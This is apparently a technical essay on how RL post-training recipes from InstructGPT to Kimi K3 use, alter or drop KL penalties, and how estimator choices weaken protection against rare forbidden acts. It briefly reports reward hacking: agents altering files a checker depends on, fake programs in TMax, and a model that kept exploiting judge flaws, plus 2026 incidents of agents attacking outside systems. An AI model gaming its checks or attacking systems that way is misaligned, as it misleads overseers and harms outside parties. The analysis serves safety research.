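InstructGPT's 2022 recipe used a frozen supervised model as the reference policy throughout reinforcement learning. Many of the reasoning and agent recipes published since 2025 differ. Some have no KL penalty, and others penalize distance from a recent copy of the policy, so the reference changes during training. Some that keep a separate reference calculate the penalty in a way that restrains rare acts much less than one would expect from its coefficient.

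### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) gives the model's full training objective. *Recent reasoning research*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reviews the first wave of open reasoning recipes. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the penalty formulas that several recipes use. Lambert's lecture briefly describes each of the 2026 agent recipes, including TMax, the terminal-agent recipe he worked on.

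| Recipe | Penalizes distance from | Form of the penalty | Stated reason | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Frozen supervised model | Log-ratio in the reward, β = 0.02 | Limits over-optimization of the reward model | Ouyang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Separate reference policy | k3 term in the loss | k3 is an unbiased estimate of the divergence | Liu and colleagues |
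| Kimi K2, 2025 | Previous version of the policy | Log-ratio in a squared loss | Stable learning | *Kimi K2 Technical Report* |
| ProRL, 2025 | Reference policy with periodic resets | k2 term in the loss | Prevents overfitting in long training | Liu and colleagues |
| DAPO, 2025 | No penalty | None | Better performance | Liu and colleagues |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 2025 | No penalty | None | Best stability and final performance | Interconnects |
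| GLM-5, 2026 | No penalty | None | Faster improvement | Lambert |
| TMax, 2026 | No penalty | None | A small penalty lowered reward | Lambert |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | No penalty | None | None given | Lambert |

None of the stated reasons, for or against the penalty, mentions habits of conduct learned by imitation.

### What the Kimi models penalize

Accounts of Moonshot's Kimi models conflict. Lambert says that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, while UK AISI's researchers say that Kimi does use a penalty. For K2, Moonshot's own report settles the matter, and each side turns out to be partly right. For each problem, the previous version of the policy writes a group of responses, and training then minimizes the average of

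[reward(y) − average reward − τ × log(policy(y)/previous policy(y))]²

The log-ratio is the same one used in the KL penalty, and τ corresponds to β. The squared term is zero when the policy gives a response its previous probability multiplied by exp[(reward − average reward)/τ], which is close to the closed-form optimum for a penalized reward. K2 therefore has a KL-type penalty, but it measures distance from the model that generated the latest batch of responses, and the formula does not include the supervised model.

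*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats this as a reference reset in every round of training, and reports that K2's predecessor, Kimi k1.5, does the same. This type of loss does not require a moving reference, since two related algorithms, A\*-PO and SPO, keep a fixed reference in the log-ratio.

Violations that earn reward can therefore multiply from round to round, as with the resets described earlier. Moonshot does not give a value for τ in its description of the algorithm. Even at τ = 1, which would be a very strong penalty toward a fixed reference, a violation that starts at one in a million and earns 0.5 more reward than compliance would become more common than compliance after 28 ideal rounds.

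The penalty has no effect on the first update after each new batch, because the policy and its previous version are still identical, so the log-ratio is zero. It begins to act only if training makes further updates on the same responses.

Lambert's statement is thus correct for K2 if "reference policy" means a frozen model. For *Kimi K3*, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot presented in July 2026, the evidence for the claim is his account.

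### Why developers removed it

The most common argument for dropping the penalty is that a program is harder to fool than a learned reward model. According to Interconnects, many researchers say the penalty is unnecessary when there is no reward model to over-optimize, and Lambert calls verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimization. The argument is reasonable for a checker that compares a final number with the right answer, but less convincing for agents that can alter the files the checker depends on, as the exploits in UK AISI's contest problems and the fake programs in TMax showed.

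The argument also depends on the penalty having only one purpose. As the reward becomes a better measure of the task, a developer has less need for a penalty to guard against errors in the reward, but the norms that the reward doesn't measure need as much protection as before.

Developers also remove the penalty because a reasoning model has to move far from its starting policy. Open-Reasoner-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and Interconnects explains that removing the penalty lets the model change its response length dramatically and learn new behaviors. A penalty on a whole response adds up over its tokens. If the policy diverges from its reference by 0.05 nats per token, the total divergence is 15 nats for a 300-token answer and 500 nats for a 10,000-token chain of thought. At β = 0.02, the penalties are 0.3 and 10, while the usual reward for a correct answer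 is 1. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty on the longer response is 0.5.

Interconnects limits this argument to base models and says a penalty could still help when reinforcement learning starts from an instruction-tuned model. That case matters most here because an instruction-tuned model has more established behavior to lose.

Lambert adds that on-policy training limits drift even without a penalty. He cites the forgetting studies and an experiment in which models learned to navigate with compass directions and then had to use left and right instead. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The experiment is good evidence about skills closely related to the training task, but not about rules that a model is rewarded for breaking.

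A frozen reference also takes up memory and computing time, because the training system has to score every response under both models. K2 has a trillion parameters, so a second copy of its weights takes two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. K2's training system already moves one engine's data off the processors while the other is working. A penalty toward the previous policy needs much less memory and computing time, because the system can record that policy's probabilities as it generates the responses.

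Some results are evidence against dropping the penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a corrected KL term with a new way of limiting large updates, and its method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on two years of AIME problems. A penalty therefore need not make a model worse at mathematics. But the method updates the reference periodically, as ProRL's does, so it gives no lasting protection to the original model's conduct.

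### Limits on drift from the sampling model

Lambert describes a shift in 2026 from penalizing distance from a reference policy to limiting distance from the model that generated the training samples. This is because of how developers now train agents. One program, the inference engine, generates the responses, and another, the training engine, updates the weights. The two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, and long tasks widen the gap. K2's system pauses unfinished tasks and resumes them in the next round, so a single response can contain text from different versions of the policy.

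Training corrects for the gap between the current policy and the sampling model by weighting each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling model. This ratio is unreliable for rare tokens. If a token's probability is 0.0001 under the sampling model and 0.001 under the current policy, that token gets ten times the weight, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. In TMax, instability grew once a task ran past 10 model turns and was absent below 5. Lambert concludes that agent training now fails because of drift from the sampling model, and that drift from the starting model is no longer the main difficulty.

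The usual remedy, from PPO, clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so that moving the ratio past a limit doesn't improve the objective any further. DAPO raises the upper limit, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster. More recent methods drop a token from the update when its probability has moved too far. TMax does this with DPPO and GLM-5 with IcePop, while Kimi K3 drops tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a permitted interval.

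These limits control how fast a policy changes, but not how far it moves in total. Suppose each round can raise a token's probability by at most 20%. A token that begins a forbidden act, with an initial probability of one in a million, can pass 50% after 72 rounds without exceeding the limit, and TMax trained for 500 steps. The new policy becomes the sampling model after every round, so the objective does not depend on how rare the act was originally. Dropping a token from an update removes only that token's contribution, whereas a KL penalty toward a frozen model keeps pulling the policy back.

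*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained two Qwen models on responses from policies that lagged far behind the current one. Training was unstable without a penalty, and a penalty toward the frozen starting model with β = 0.005 stabilized it. At that strength, the break-even advantage for a one-in-a-million act is 0.069, so this penalty would protect a rule only against small rewards for breaking it.

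Developers can also measure the distance from the starting model without penalizing it. Lambert shows a run of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, with no penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy. Practitioners watch the divergence mainly because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Tools for controlling it have become less common. TRL, a public training library, once included a controller that adjusted β to keep the divergence within a budget, but its developers removed it in a rewrite.

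### Three ways to estimate the divergence

A recipe that reports a β may still restrain the policy less than that number implies. Training estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses, and researchers use three formulas for the contribution of each sample:

- k1 = log(policy/reference)
- k2 = ½ × [log(policy/reference)]²
- k3 = reference/policy − 1 + log(policy/reference)

In the earlier example of a question asked in French, they give these values:

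| Reply | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer in French | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.336 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Short answer in French | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Full answer in English | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.386 | 0.961 | 0.636 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.317 | 0.437 | 0.317 |

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the true divergence, 0.317 nats, while k2 overstates it. In this example k3 also varies less from reply to reply than k1 does, and it is never negative. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's designers were wrong to choose k3 for these properties, because an accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee that training will reduce it.

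The estimate's effect on the policy depends on whether the developer puts it in the reward or the loss. A penalty in the reward acts as a fixed score, and training makes responses with a high penalty less likely. When the penalty is in the loss, the software differentiates it, but the derivative omits the effect of policy changes on which responses the policy samples. Either way, the penalty pulls down the log-probability of each sampled response. For a reverse KL penalty, the correct pull is β × log(policy/reference).

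| Arrangement | Pull on a reply, divided by β | For the English answer |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (InstructGPT) | log(policy/reference) | 1.386 |
| k2 in the loss (ProRL) | log(policy/reference) | 1.386 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 1 − reference/policy | 0.75 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the first two rows are equal for fresh samples, treating a whole response as a single choice.

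### A penalty with no effect, and one that saturates

With k1 in the loss, training pushes down the probability of every sampled reply equally hard, regardless of how likely the reply is under the reference. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel on average, and the reference has no influence. A developer who made this mistake could report a strong penalty that did not hold the model near the reference. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way with β = 0.5, and the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a run without a penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* found the same for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at low β. At β = 1 the added noise made training unstable, and a Llama model was unstable at every setting tested except 0.1.

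Putting k3 in the reward is worse. If the policy gives the short French answer with probability 0.001 and the reference gives it with probability 0.20, k3 is about 194. This large penalty falls on a reply that the policy should give more often, so training makes it even rarer. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, training with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β from 0.05 to 1.

GRPO's use of k3 in the loss restrains the policy, and training with it is stable. But its pull on a reply that has become more common never exceeds β. When the policy gives a reply 1,000 times as often as the reference did, the correct pull is 6.9β and GRPO's is 0.999β. The pull on a reply that has become rarer can be extreme. If the reply is 1,000 times rarer, the correct pull is −6.9β and GRPO's is −999β, which can destabilize training when such a reply is sampled.

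*A Comedy of Estimators* shows that GRPO's average pull is that of a forward KL penalty at each token. This changes what the penalty protects. Consider a model that chooses at a single token whether to commit a forbidden act, with reference probability p and current probability a. If the act earns m more than the alternative, training settles where

a × (1 − a) × m = β × (a − p)

The break-even advantage for a very rare act is then about 2β, as with the forward penalty described earlier. For an act with p of one in a million, an advantage of 0.2 and β = 0.05, the optimal probability is 0.005% under the intended reverse penalty and 75% under GRPO's formula. The most widely copied form of the penalty in reasoning RL therefore gives rules that are almost never broken little of the protection that the intended penalty would provide.

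In both comparisons on language models, k3 in the loss did worse than the alternative. Liu and colleagues ran k2 and k3 in the loss at β = 0.5, and the k2 policy stayed closer to its reference than the k3 policy did. Both runs earned less reward than a run without a penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports better test scores with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain on mathematics was 6% for the Qwen model and 16% for the Llama model. On university science questions, which were outside the training, it was 19% for Qwen and 4% for Llama. Higher values of β lowered scores with either method. Neither study counted rule violations, so the effect on rare forbidden acts is a prediction from the formula.

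### The missing importance weight

GRPO's penalty has another error when the samples come from an older version of the policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that each sample should then carry an importance weight, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one, and that GRPO leaves this weight out of the KL term. If a token had a probability of 0.01 when the responses were sampled and has 0.05 now, its KL term should have a weight of five, but GRPO gives it a weight of one. The error is largest for behavior whose probability is growing fastest.

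The corrected term multiplies k3 by the weight. Because the software differentiates the weight as well, the pull becomes

weight × [k3 + 1 − reference/policy] = weight × log(policy/reference)

For the English answer, the sum in brackets is 0.636 + 0.75, which restores the correct value of 1.386. The same correction removes the ceiling on the pull, even for fresh samples whose weight equals 1. It still works token by token, so it does not account for how one token changes the penalty on later tokens.

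According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, incorrect versions of the penalty have spread to widely used public libraries. A published β is therefore hard to interpret unless the recipe also states the penalty's formula and whether it is applied in the reward or the loss. For an act with a reference probability of one in a million, β = 0.05 gives a break-even advantage of 0.69 with k1 in the reward, 0.10 with k3 in the loss, and zero with k1 in the loss.

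Liu and colleagues suggest a squared-error penalty like the one in MiniMax-01, another open model, for developers who need maximum stability, because the penalty's pull toward the reference policy always stays between −β and β. This limit avoids explosive updates, but it also means that any sufficiently large reward overrides the penalty, however rare the rewarded act was under the reference policy.

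### What recipes use in place of the penalty

To repair the losses on public language benchmarks, InstructGPT's developers supplemented the KL penalty with a term that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining text. K2's recipe has a similar term, called a PTX loss, but applies it to high-quality examples that Moonshot's staff selected by hand. Moonshot says this prevents the model from forgetting valuable data and substantially improves generalization.

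Unlike a KL penalty, such a term can train the model on any situation for which there is an example, not only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. But it covers only the conduct those examples show. Like a forward KL penalty, it does little to make a rare violation rarer.

K2's developers also turned many norms into rewards:

- For safety, people wrote starting prompts on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model rewrites them as increasingly devious attacks, K2 or another target model responds, and a judge model decides whether the attack succeeded.
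- For instruction following, a separate check looks for responses that claim to have met a requirement without doing so.
- For factual honesty, a judge model looks for sentences that make a claim without support in the context.
- For open-ended requests, K2 compares its own responses in pairs against written rubrics. Some of these describe the values Moonshot wants the assistant to have, and others are there to prevent reward hacking.

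A reward for keeping a norm reduces or reverses the advantage of breaking it, and can be far stronger than a penalty with a small β. But, like a filter, it protects only the norms that someone has listed, and the policy can exploit the judge, which is a learned scorer. K2 scores its own open-ended responses, and Moonshot keeps updating the scoring with results from tasks that a program can check, which may help to keep the scores accurate. UK AISI's experiment with a deduction for misleading reasoning gives reason for caution, because the model became candid but kept exploiting the flaws. K2's published results compare the finished model with its competitors and do not separate the effect of each safeguard.

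The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish their reference policy, their β or the formula they use. Lambert's book on RLHF describes cutting-edge work on post-training as "often hidden within large technology companies". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a KL penalty, or its absence, explains how deployed closed models behave. The same is true of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems.
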